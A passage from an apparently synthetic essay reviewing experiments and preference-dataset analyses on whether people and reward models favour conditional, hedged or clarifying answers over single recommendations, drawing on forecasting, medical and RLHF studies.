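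A list of diseases doesn't tell the patient what to do, so doctors add "safety-netting", advice on which changes in symptoms should bring the patient back. "If the headache gets worse, come back" is a very ordinary conditional answer. Cox and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to seek further help if their symptoms persisted or worsened. Most said very likely after either video, and the difference between the videos wasn't significant. These were stated intentions in an imagined situation, where returning to the hospital took no effort or money.

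The systematic review *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* found that explicit statements such as "not sure" had mixed effects on patients' experience. It also found a link between trust and giving patients plans for responding to the uncertainty. Doctors who make such plans may also communicate better in other ways, which could explain the link. But the link makes sense, because hearing "it could be either of these" is worrying, and a plan for each possibility gives the patient something to do about it.

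### Several forecasts on one chart

Advice sometimes sets out several outcomes because it draws on several forecasters. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 20 teams sent weekly forecasts to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which displayed them along with a summary forecast based on their medians. The teams gave different values for the same quantity and didn't say what the outcome depended on, so their forecasts weren't conditional answers. But they show how people cope when an adviser offers many numbers instead of one.

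In *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff showed 309 Americans ten separate forecasts, a summary, or both. Participants then advised imaginary friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child to school. The friends had set a limit of 300 new cases per 100,000 people. Of those who saw only the separate forecasts, 37.5% advised sending the child, compared with 49.0% of those who saw only the summary and 55.4% of those who saw both.

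Two forecasts that allowed for very high case numbers seem to have caused much of the difference. People who saw the separate forecasts first and then the summary moved their estimates of case numbers close to everyone else's, but their advice stayed more cautious. The order in which an answer presents possible outcomes may therefore matter even if readers eventually see all of them.

Participants also rated how helpful the charts were for giving advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, the separate forecasts averaged 3.3, the summary 3.6 and the two together 3.5, and the differences weren't significant. Helpfulness ratings were also similar in a second experiment, about flu vaccination, which varied the order of the separate forecasts. That experiment provides less evidence about decisions, because more than nine in ten participants recommended vaccination whichever order they saw.

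Seeing several possible outcomes can make people less cautious. Yang and colleagues describe hurricane research in which people who saw separate storm tracks expected less damage, and perceived less uncertainty, than people who saw a shaded cone. Viewers seemed to take the tracks as limits on where the storm could go. In another experiment, people who saw animated sets of tracks were less likely to evacuate. With floods, experts who saw separate forecasts were also more likely to "wait and see" before ordering an evacuation.

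Conditional answers could mislead people in the same way, since a short list of cases can look like a complete one. An owner who reads about renewal and non-renewal may not consider that the client could renew for half the work.

The most direct evidence on what people like comes from everyday weather forecasts. Yang and colleagues report that Greis and colleagues (2017) found that people preferred separate forecasts to a summary, and liked having both side by side better than either alone. The preference was especially strong when the stakes were higher, such as for a wedding or a trip. Those displays were much simpler than the pandemic charts. If the result carries over to written advice, people would most welcome a conditional answer when it also has a bottom line and when the decision matters enough to justify the time spent reading.

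### After the forecast misses

Central banks face the same choice when they publish inflation forecasts. They can give a single forecast or a fan chart, which surrounds the central forecast with shaded bands for the range of likely outcomes. In 2024, the Bernanke Review of the Bank of England's forecasting recommended that the Bank stop using fan charts (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, *Anchors aweigh?*, 2026). Bernanke still wanted the Bank to communicate uncertainty, but argued that fan charts added little to what it could convey more directly. An expert reader's complaint about a format doesn't imply that the public dislikes uncertain forecasts.

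In a working paper for the Bank, McMahon and colleagues tested how the public reacts to the spread around a single forecast. They left scenarios out of this version of the research, so their experiments don't cover forecasts tied to different conditions.

In the first part, 300 members of the public and 75 experts looked at inflation forecasts in several formats. Both groups found single forecasts easiest to understand and fan charts second easiest. The public gave them average scores of 4.9 and 4.1 out of 7. The paper's tables label this measure "Liked?", but participants rated only how easy the graph was to understand, and people may well like a chart that takes some effort. Half of the public misread the single forecast as showing little uncertainty, although it gave no information about uncertainty.

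The second part tested how people react when a forecast misses. Participants predicted inflation in an imaginary economy, then saw the central bank's forecast as either a single line or a fan chart. They then learned that the first year's inflation had differed from the forecast, and saw an updated one. They could revise their predictions at each stage and earned more for accuracy. The abstract gives the sample as 1,600 participants, but the description of the method gives it as 1,600 observations, with two rounds per person.

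At first, people who saw the single forecast made inflation predictions about 0.03 percentage points closer to the bank's than people who saw a fan chart. After misses that carried inflation away from the bank's longer-term forecast, the fan chart group stayed closer. Their advantage was about 0.25 points after large misses on the high side, the most damaging kind. Across all kinds of misses, the two formats did about equally well, and once the bank issued a new forecast, the remaining differences weren't significant.

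McMahon and colleagues call the fan chart an "insurance policy" for the bank's credibility. They inferred credibility from how closely people's predictions kept to the bank's forecast, rather than asking people whether they trusted the bank. Fan charts also led people to give somewhat wider ranges for their own predictions, especially when the bands covered 90% of outcomes. This was an improvement, because most people's ranges were far too narrow.

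Raters seldom see how advice turns out, so they judge it when the single forecast has a small advantage and would miss the fan chart's later benefit. Scenarios might offer similar protection if people remember the warning.

### Dislike or misuse?

The evidence that people misuse advice with several outcomes is stronger than the evidence that they dislike it. The production experiment had a right answer, and scenarios moved people away from it. The contrast effect is also an error. But the fishery experiment suggests that misuse isn't inevitable, and that people do better when the task calls for a plan that works in several futures. As for dislike, a minority of Cox's participants found the extra possibilities confusing or frightening, but most chose the doctor who mentioned them. People also rated the pandemic charts about as helpful with ten forecasts as with one.

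If raters react to scenario answers as these people did, they might reward an answer for describing several futures, rather than penalize it, even when it leaves the user less able to decide. A scenario answer would deserve that reward if it did some of the work that Goodwin's students had to do alone, by giving the likelihood of each case, what to do in each, and an early sign that one of them is coming true. None of these experiments had people choose between such an answer and a single forecast.

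## What do preference datasets reward?

Developers train reward models on preference datasets, which record raters' choices between answers. These datasets are therefore more direct evidence about RLHF than experiments with human advisers. But raters seldom explain their choices, so researchers have to compare the preferred answers with the rejected ones. Early studies of this kind looked at how confident an answer sounded.

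In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to change the tone. One instruction asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answer and another for an authoritative one. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer's quality from 1 to 5, and another rated how assertive it sounded. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, and the answers written to sound unsure received the lowest quality ratings.

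But many of the unsure answers were worse. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. The instruction to sound uncertain also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and an earlier part of the study had found that refusing lowered quality ratings more than any other error. So the low ratings reflect a mixture of hedging, refusing and answering the wrong question. The study didn't examine conditional answers. People may also perceive an answer as more assertive because it is good.

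The results on factual errors are harder to dismiss. The researchers checked a sample of answers themselves, leaving out refusals. Crowdworkers overlooked errors, and overlooked more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the unsure answers contained more errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, apparently because the unsure answers were shorter and made fewer claims. A rater who can't check whether the design firm should sign its lease may rely on tone in the same way.

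### Counting hedges

Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. The datasets covered web questions, summaries, general instructions, and Anthropic's conversations for training a helpful and harmless assistant. The researchers searched them for phrases that express doubt, such as "I think it's", or certainty, such as "I'm certain it's".

| | Answers raters chose | Answers raters rejected |
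|---|---|---|
| Contain an expression of doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain an expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

The difference for hedges is statistically significant but small. Assuming raters chose and rejected equal numbers of answers, they chose about 47% of the hedged answers, compared with the 50% expected if hedges made no difference. They chose about 48% of the answers that expressed certainty, so they showed no preference for added confidence.

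The two kinds of phrase differ a little more in comparisons within pairs. Raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than answers that expressed certainty. Raters still chose hedged answers more than 40% of the time, whether those figures are relative differences or percentage points.

Even this small penalty may be a reaction to wrong answers rather than to hedging. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine language models on exam questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. If hedged answers in the preference datasets were also wrong more often, raters who cared only about accuracy would have rejected more of them.

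The reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias against hedging than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges -1.86. Under the usual formula for converting reward scores into predicted choices, the gap of almost six points between plain openings and hedges implies that raters would choose the plain opening more than 99% of the time. In the training data, raters were only slightly more likely to choose a plain answer than a hedged one.

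This comparison is rough because the reward model scored unfinished sentences about trivia, while the raters judged whole answers on many subjects. The model also dates from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently. But the scores suggest that a reward model can turn a weak tendency among raters into a strong one.

A search for such phrases would probably classify "If your client renews, sign; otherwise, keep renting by the month" as plain, and plain answers did best.

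### Finding features without choosing them first

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identified how paired answers tend to differ, then checked which of those differences predicted raters' choices. They applied this method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems. The remaining questions are closer to advice, since people can reasonably disagree about the best reply.

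Suppose one answer to the lease question is "Sign the lease" and the other gives a recommendation for each case. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers subtract one list from the other to describe how the answers differ, but people can't interpret the resulting numbers directly.

The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the differences from a limited set of features. It learns a separate set of 32 features for each dataset and uses about four, on average, to describe each pair of answers. This limit encourages the network to find distinct, recognizable differences, such as the use of bullet points or a refusal to help. The sign of each feature shows which answer has more of it.

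A language model names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describing the difference in plain words. Another model then uses that description to label 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels match the network's values better than chance would explain.

The last step is a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature is related to raters' choices:

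$$\Pr(\text{rater chooses A}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here, $z$ is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their lengths. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. A positive $\beta$ means raters tend to choose the answer with more of the feature when length is held constant. Controlling for length is important for conditional answers, which are usually longer because they cover more than one case.

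Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate, which is the difference between an answer's chance of winning when it has more of the feature and its chance when the other answer does. A change of -14 percentage points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other answer wins about 57%. This is easy to misread as a drop from 50% to 36%.

The features capture a good deal of what raters respond to. On average, they achieve about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over random guessing, though the share is 93% for LMArena and only 30% for HH-RLHF. The researchers also compared the features with 5,000 of the raters' written explanations of their choices. About 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four most active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

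### What raters chose

Six of the seven datasets have features relevant to hedging or conditional answers. On LMArena, a public website, visitors compare answers from different models and vote for the one they prefer. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Zhou and colleagues also used. PRISM participants discussed their values and controversial topics with AI models, while PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety and harmful requests. In Community Alignment, people chose among four answers that a single model had written to reflect different values. In the Reddit dataset, people rather than models wrote the answers, and readers' upvotes determine which one counts as preferred.

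The table gives the most relevant of Movva and colleagues' features. The last column converts each change into an approximate win rate.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Closest form | Change (points) | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | Refusal | -31 | 34.5% |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | Hedge, mixed with disclaimers | -21 | 39.5% |
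| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | Hedge, mixed with non-answers | -14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | Non-answer | -10 | 45% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | Single answer | -8 | 46% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | Single answer | +8 | 54% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | Single answer | +9 | 54.5% |
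| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative language instead of assertive statements | Hedge | +3 | 51.5% |
| LMArena | Offers options and analysis instead of one polished output | Several options | 0 | 50% |
| Community Alignment | Takes a broad approach without singling out any element | Several options | +3 | 51.5% |
| Community Alignment | Frames the answer as dependent on the person's preferences and circumstances | Conditional answer | +1 | 50.5% |

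Raters clearly disfavored answers that avoided the question. It is much less clear that they disfavored answers that expressed uncertainty, because most of the labels that mention uncertainty also cover worse faults. In HH-RLHF, for example, "I'm not sure, but you should probably sign the lease" would get the same label as a reply that changed the subject.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, definitive answers had a 9-point advantage over answers that hedged or refused, but a separate feature showed a 3-point advantage for tentative language over assertive language. The second effect is small, and a tentative reply to a harmful request may just be the safer one. Still, the opposite directions of the two effects suggest that refusals account for much of the apparent penalty for hedging.

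Another study of PRISM supports the same conclusion. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalyzed 29,347 answers that 1,396 participants had rated from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote each one. Answers that were one standard deviation higher in their use of phrases such as "as an AI" or "I cannot provide" were rated 2.14 points lower. For cautionary phrases such as "consult a" and "it is important to note", the difference was 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero.

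Neither list of phrases included simple hedges such as "I'm not sure", so the study didn't measure hedging directly. Cautionary phrases were also almost unrelated to how safe participants thought an answer was, so they are a doubtful measure of caution. The ratings do show that people can dislike disclaimers and refusals without minding a warning.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,000 conversations from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. It used a language model to mark which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and compared those marks with people's votes. The measure, strength, is the number of votes for the answer with more of the trait minus the number against it, divided by the total number of comparisons. Pairs that don't differ in the trait count as zero.

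Confident statements had a strength of +0.10, and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty had a strength of -0.05. A strength of -0.05 means that for every 100 comparisons, answers that acknowledged more uncertainty lost five more than they won. Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty had a strength close to zero in PRISM and in MultiPref, a dataset with both expert and non-expert raters.

A strength of -0.05 is about the same size as the -21 points that Movva and colleagues found for cautious framing on the same website, once we account for how often the framing differed. Cautious framing distinguished only 22% of the pairs, so a 21-point disadvantage in those pairs comes to a little under five lost votes per 100 comparisons overall. The studies used overlapping data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but it does show that the result doesn't depend on one method. It also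 shows that caution can be a large disadvantage where it appears and still explain few of the votes overall.

### Answers that depend on the person

Of these features, the one from Community Alignment is the closest to a conditional answer. The two answers differed on it in about one pair in eight, and the answer that put more emphasis on the person's preferences and circumstances won about as often as it lost. Effects were statistically significant for 29 of the 31 features in this dataset, so the sample was large enough to detect very small differences. The 1-point advantage, even if real, would be hard to notice in practice. This feature shows no sign of the penalty that cautious framing received on LMArena.

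In one example of the feature at its best, a rater chose an answer because of its conditions. The question was apparently about how well someone needs to speak a language to work in it. The winning answer recommended B1 or B2, the intermediate levels on a European scale, for most jobs, and the advanced C1 level for senior or research positions. The rater explained that they liked how the answer distinguished between careers, and complained that another response was "too strict".

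However, the label also covers weaker replies. It would fit "The best choice depends on your needs," which doesn't tell the reader what to do. Raters may have rewarded conditional answers that gave useful advice and rejected those that didn't, leaving an average close to zero. Community Alignment also found that answers with direct, practical suggestions had a 36-point advantage over those that reframed the question in ethical or philosophical terms, which makes this explanation plausible. A conditional answer can give practical suggestions for each case, but only if it goes beyond "it depends."

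Community Alignment raters also started the conversations themselves. So unlike raters who judge answers to other people's questions, they could in principle tell which case in a conditional answer applied to them. But some may have made up questions for the study and had no circumstances in mind.

Chen and colleagues counted many phrases in PRISM that mark different viewpoints, including "depends on", "on the other hand", "critics" and "both sides". In the later turns of conversations, where people compared two answers from the same model, these phrases had almost no relation to ratings (0.01 points per standard deviation). People seemed to notice the phrases, though, because they judged chosen answers with more of them as better at summarizing different viewpoints.

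Before their conversations, the participants rated the importance of multiple viewpoints at 76 out of 100 on average. Those who gave especially high ratings didn't reward viewpoint phrases noticeably more than others. So what participants say they want, as with the MBA students and local planners described earlier, may be a poor guide to what they choose. But most of these phrases concern disagreement between people, and only "depends on" suggests conditional advice.

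Two LMArena features involve giving several options. Offering options and analysis instead of one polished result made no difference to the win rate, while leaving out lists and multiple options or steps had a 6-point advantage. The second label could equally describe a single recommendation or a reply without bullet points. Neither feature shows whether the options came with conditions for choosing among them.

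Movva and colleagues also had a language model label 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets to see whether the same feature had the same effect in each. This time they defined "dependent on individual preferences and context" and "expresses uncertainty or lack of knowledge" as separate features, which most of the original labels don't clearly distinguish. Across all 12 features, the size of raters' preferences varied widely between datasets, and some preferences changed direction. The near-zero result in Community Alignment therefore may not hold for LMArena or HH-RLHF.

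### Why the datasets disagree

People want different kinds of answers to different questions. PRISM encouraged participants to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Participants marked down both definitive opinions and responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering. Responses that declined to give an opinion lost 14 points. Participants seem to have wanted a substantive answer that didn't take sides. Reddit users who ask for advice often have to act on the problem they describe, which may be why definitive answers did better there. The owner of the design firm is in a similar position.

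An answer can also lose because it includes something irrelevant to the question. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability had a 34-point disadvantage, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the theme was often irrelevant. Someone who asked what to wear to a formal event, for instance, received advice about renting clothes to protect the environment. "It depends" could lose for the same reason when the answer doesn't depend on much, so a low average win rate wouldn't show whether raters penalize relevant conditions.

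How researchers produce the answers also affects what they can learn. PRISM used 21 models, some of which declined to discuss certain topics, so its pairs often differ in whether the model engaged. An uncertain reply in PRISM may have lost because only the other reply answered the question. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with different values, so raters usually compared a conditional answer with another substantive one, which makes it a better test of whether they penalize conditions.

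A dataset can show a preference about conditional answers only if some of its pairs contain one conditional answer and one single answer. Most of these datasets have no feature for this difference, which could mean that few pairs differ in this way or that 32 features are too few to isolate it. When Movva and colleagues allowed 128 features for Community Alignment, the number of distinct, reliable ones rose from 24 to 72. A finer analysis might separate "if you want a research job, aim for C1" from "it depends on your goals".

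Raters also differ between datasets. LMArena's voters are volunteers, while PRISM and many other datasets use paid crowdworkers. Findeis and colleagues compared experts and non-experts on the same 10,000 MultiPref conversations and found that both groups favored similar traits, but experts favored them less strongly. The strength of the preference for longer answers was about 0.31 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts. Experts may rely less on surface features, although this comparison doesn't show how they react to conditional answers.

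Some of the disagreement probably comes from the labels. In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question had a 7-point advantage, but asking for clarification instead of giving substantive advice also had a 3-point advantage. These labels describe nearly opposite behaviors, so both results should have favored the same one. A short description can't capture everything a feature responds to, and the researchers recommend reading examples before drawing conclusions from a label. A difference of one or two points between features is therefore weak evidence on its own.

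### Correlations and prompts

All of these analyses find correlations. In Movva and colleagues' data, nobody added or removed an answer's conditions and asked raters to choose again. Other differences between the answers, such as which model wrote them and how accurate they were, could explain the results. The researchers point out that a model can learn a feature from raters' choices even if that feature didn't cause them. If conditional answers lost because weaker models wrote them, a reward model could still learn to score conditional answers lower.

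Formatting could contribute to the 1-point advantage of conditional answers, because the main regressions controlled for length but not for formatting. In Community Alignment, answers written as prose instead of lists had a 48-point disadvantage, by far the largest effect in the dataset. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text brought a 19-point advantage. A conditional answer fits naturally into a list, with one item for each case, so raters might choose it for its layout even if they are indifferent to its conditions or dislike them.

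Length could also help or hurt a conditional answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, more than twice the penalty for refusals and disclaimers. A second branch makes an answer longer, so raters might reward it for its apparent thoroughness. But PRISM's designers capped the length of answers, and 12.9% of those in the analysis stopped mid-sentence. Raters might therefore not have seen the second branch of a conditional answer.

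The prompts are also a limitation, since none of the seven datasets concentrates on forecasts or strategy. The published examples from Community Alignment include planning a bike tour, booking a flight and building a first website. Good answers to such questions usually depend on the person's budget, experience or taste, and seldom on future conditions, such as whether a client will renew a contract. The even split in Community Alignment is therefore some evidence about advice that depends on the person, but very little about scenario answers.

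## What do people choose when the assistant does not know their circumstances?

The owner of the design firm may know that the client has renewed but not have said so. An assistant that lacks such a fact can guess and give a single answer, cover each case in a conditional answer, or ask a clarifying question. Preference datasets seldom contain all three as replies to the same message. A few researchers have deliberately produced such replies and had people choose between them or use them.

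### All the answers, or a question first

In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, Lee and colleagues (2023) drew 100 questions from a collection of ambiguous factual questions. One question in the collection is who *Catch Me If You Can* is based on, where the title could mean the film, the book or the musical. For each of the 100 questions, three people chose between getting the answers to every reading at once and answering a clarifying question first to get only the answer they wanted. They could also call the two equal.

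A majority preferred the clarifying question for 59% of the questions and the full set of answers for 33%. The other 8% had no majority. People who preferred to be asked found this easy, concise and interactive, and liked its clear guidance. Those who preferred the full set found it clearer and more specific.

The number of readings seems to matter. All three people preferred the clarifying question in 23 cases, some with few readings and some with many. All three preferred the full set in only five cases, none with more than three readings. Five cases are too few to establish a cutoff, but the pattern makes sense because each extra reading adds text that most readers don't need. The lease question has only two readings, so it is the kind of question where the full set did best.

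Both options acknowledged the missing information, so the experiment doesn't show how a conditional answer would compare with a guess. The raters also judged the clarifying question together with the answer it would lead to. That may be why clarifying questions did better here than in HH-RLHF, where raters saw only the next reply and the results were mixed. Lee's raters only imagined the effort of replying. Someone who has to type a reply and wait for the answer might be more willing to read a conditional answer that includes a case that doesn't apply to them.

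### Acting on an old preference, offering options or asking

Dey and colleagues included guessing in the comparison. They studied dialogues in which an assistant has learned something about the user's tastes. In their example, a user says she prefers savory food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and later still says she has come to enjoy something sweet. Her preference is first established, then uncertain, then revised. The study used 500 dialogues in five languages. Three raters chose the reply they preferred in each dialogue, which gave about 1,500 choices.

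| Strategy | Example | Chosen when preference established | Chosen when uncertain | Chosen when revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the old preference | Recommends a savory galette | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Offer options | Suggests galettes or hot sandwiches | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Ask an open question | Asks if the user wants a light or a filling meal | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check the old preference | Asks if the user still wants something savory | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
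| Drop the old preference | Notes that the user's tastes seem to have changed and starts afresh | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

When the user's preference was uncertain, raters chose the reply with options about three times as often as the one that acted on the old preference. When the preference was established, they chose the reply that acted on it nine times out of ten and the one with options one time in 25. Whether these raters favored a reply that left the choice open depended on how much the assistant already knew about the user's wishes.

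Options and questions did about equally well in the uncertain cases. The researchers tried all 15 ways of dividing the five strategies into two groups, and the best-fitting division grouped options with both kinds of question. But the two kinds of question together received 55.4% of the choices. Raters who wanted the assistant to ask had to split their votes between the two, so the table doesn't show whether options would beat a question in a direct comparison.

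The reply with options suggests two places to eat without saying who should choose which, so it isn't quite a conditional answer. A conditional answer would say, "If you still want something savory, try the galettes; if not, try the cake shop." That might make the choice easier, or it might sound labored in a conversation about lunch. None of the five strategies offers options and recommends one, so the study can't show whether adding a recommendation would have won more votes.

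The guess in this study was also unusually weak, because the conversation had already cast doubt on the preference it relied on. A guess like "Sign the lease" might have done better, since it contradicts nothing the owner has said.

The raters may not have been typical either. Dey and colleagues recruited people with experience judging dialogues, tested them on sample items and gave them a codebook defining the five strategies. The paper describes this training as part of a check on dialogue quality. If the same people made the choices in the table, they may already have learned which replies the researchers considered suitable.

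### Assistants still guess

Models act on a user's old preference much more often than raters choose replies that do so. Dey and colleagues had eight models write their own replies to similar dialogues. When the preference was uncertain, acting on it was the main strategy in 59% of the models' replies, while raters had chosen such replies 8.5% of the time. When the user had revised the preference, the figures were 52% and 6.2%.

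However, the models could recognize better replies. When the preference was uncertain, they picked a suitable reply from four candidates 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Only 37% of the replies they wrote were suitable. Explaining the strategies in the prompt didn't reliably help. It often made models more cautious, so they offered options even when the situation didn't call for them.

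If the raters used to train these models judged replies as Dey's raters did, training should have discouraged this kind of guessing. Either the training raters judge replies differently, or something other than their ratings causes the guessing.

Research agents also guess when a question lacks details. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* removed key details from benchmark questions and graded agents' reports on how well they answered the original questions. On one benchmark of scholarly questions, when all the removable details were missing, the three agents showed no sign of noticing in 74 to 93% of their replies. An agent built on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification 18% of the time, and the other two about 1% or less. Scores fell by 60 to 65%. On the benchmarks where the researchers checked citations, missing details didn't make the citations significantly less accurate, so a user could receive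 a well-supported report on the wrong question.

Stating an assumption about the missing information didn't seem to prevent the loss of quality. In three of four conditions, quality fell more when agents stated an assumption than when they ignored the gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse, because agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious.

The study sorted replies into those that asked, those that stated assumptions and those that did neither, so a report that covered several readings would count as stating assumptions. In a similar case, the researchers took a question about how temperature affects the trapping nets of a particular fungus and replaced its name with "a fungus". The agent discussed two kinds of fungal structure, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Covering several readings helps only if one of them fits the user's case closely enough.

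Telling assistants to ask more often can make conversations longer and more repetitive. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models talk with simulated users, who revealed what they meant only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. On ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation by default. When the researchers told it to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, that figure fell to 0.28, but the model repeated an average of 1.83 questions and conversations became more than twice as long. The users' original questions had an average of only 1.26 points to clarify.

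The share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions fell from 32% to 25%. A more detailed prompt about when to ask and how precisely raised it to 39%. The researchers used these flaws as signs of likely dissatisfaction instead of collecting ratings from people, and their simulation allowed only solutions and questions, with no separate category for branching answers. Still, the results suggest why a low average rating for clarifying questions could be misleading. Raters who often see repetitive or irrelevant questions may mark down questions in general, even if they would welcome a good one, and the same could be true of conditional answers.

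### Satisfied users check less

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after people answer a clarifying question. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and a preference that the initial request left open. For the lock, the requirement might be installation within a week, and the open preference was whether participants wanted to install it themselves.

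Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences and received a reply that followed their answers. The others received a reply based on a random guess at their preferences. Each participant made three decisions, and two of the three replies broke one of the fixed requirements. For example, a reply might recommend a lock that the participant could install personally, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

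| | Assistant guessed | Assistant asked |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that it understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time spent reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Few participants found answering the questions a burden, and those who answered them made fewer requests for changes based on personal taste. So asking gave people something closer to what they wanted, but it also made them more willing to accept faulty replies. Trust in the assistant didn't change significantly, but participants who had answered questions felt less need to double-check the replies. They also pointed out the mistake in fewer of the faulty replies (30%, compared with 38%), though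 this last difference wasn't significant.

The effect was strongest in the parts the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of replies when the mistake was in a part they had answered a question about, compared with 43% when it was in the remaining part. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it, or that they check less carefully when a paragraph visibly reflects their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

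Participants accepted more replies of both kinds, correct and faulty, when the assistant asked questions, but they were no worse at telling them apart. The gap between acceptance of correct and faulty replies was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Whether asking helps therefore depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how serious the mistakes are. If accepting a faulty reply is as bad as challenging a correct one, asking is better by these figures as long as no more than about half of the replies are faulty. If accepting a faulty reply is five times as bad, the limit drops to a little under one in five. This rough calculation ignores the benefit of a reply that suits the user's preferences, and some people who challenged a correct reply may just have wanted something different.

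The experiment didn't include conditional answers. These might encourage more checking, because readers have to compare each condition with the facts before choosing a branch. Or readers might trust the branch that fits too readily, as Zheng's participants did with advice that matched their answers. Either way, higher satisfaction wouldn't by itself show that users had made better decisions.

### Systems that branch on purpose

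Some researchers have built systems that give an answer for each reading of a request. Li and colleagues tested whether stating conditions improves answers, using *CondAmbigQA*, a dataset that ties each answer to a stated condition. They gave models an ambiguous question and 20 Wikipedia passages. The models either answered directly, worked out the conditions themselves before answering, or received conditions prepared by the researchers.

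Qwen2.5, one of five small models tested, had an average answer score of 0.13 without conditions, 0.30 with its own conditions and 0.39 with the prepared ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. But an AI judge scored the answers by comparing them with reference answers that were themselves conditional, so some of the improvement may reflect how closely an answer resembled the references. The study also didn't ask people which answers they preferred.

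Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to list possible readings of a request and answer each one in the same reply. In one example, a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, so the model writes a labeled database query for each reading. The labels describe what the user might have meant, like the conditions in *CondAmbigQA*. The user knows which branch applies, as with a user-side condition.

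The training method rewards giving several answers only when a request is ambiguous. For an ambiguous request, the reward is the share of the valid answers that the model finds, so a model that finds two of three scores 2/3. For an unambiguous request, the reward is the share of the model's answers that are correct, so a model that gives the right answer and one needless alternative scores 1/2. Dey's raters behaved similarly, rarely choosing a reply with options when the user's preference was clear.

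After training, the model found every valid reading for 74% of ambiguous database requests, while a much larger model that had only received instructions did so for 18% at best. The trained model had more trouble avoiding unnecessary readings. In a test with questions about a passage of text, only 41% of its answers to unambiguous questions were correct on average, about the same as before training, because it often added readings that the question didn't have. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving too many plausible readings is better than silently choosing the wrong one. For everyday questions, people might mark such replies down.

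Saparina and Lapata asked three annotators whether each stated interpretation matched the answer that came with it, but not whether they liked the replies. The annotators said yes for 90.0% of the pairs about text passages and 91.7% of the pairs about databases. The stated interpretations were therefore clear enough to help users find the answer they wanted, if users are willing to read a list.

They also compared their branching model with ACT, a system that learns to ask clarifying questions. Google Research's *Learning to clarify* describes ACT as a response to models that "overhedge" or guess what users mean instead of asking. On the questions about text passages, the branching model's answers were closer to the reference answers, with a similarity score of 83.0 compared with 75.1 for ACT. The two systems used different underlying models, which could account for some of the gap. The score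 also does not measure the effort of reading several answers, which is one reason Lee's raters may have preferred a question.

### Rating a reply by what it leads to

Zhang and colleagues suspect that raters undervalue clarifying questions because they judge only the next reply, and think this may be why assistants guess instead of asking. A guess looks complete and may happen to match what the rater had in mind, but users who meant something else would be better off with a question. To remove this error, the researchers rate replies by how the conversation turns out.

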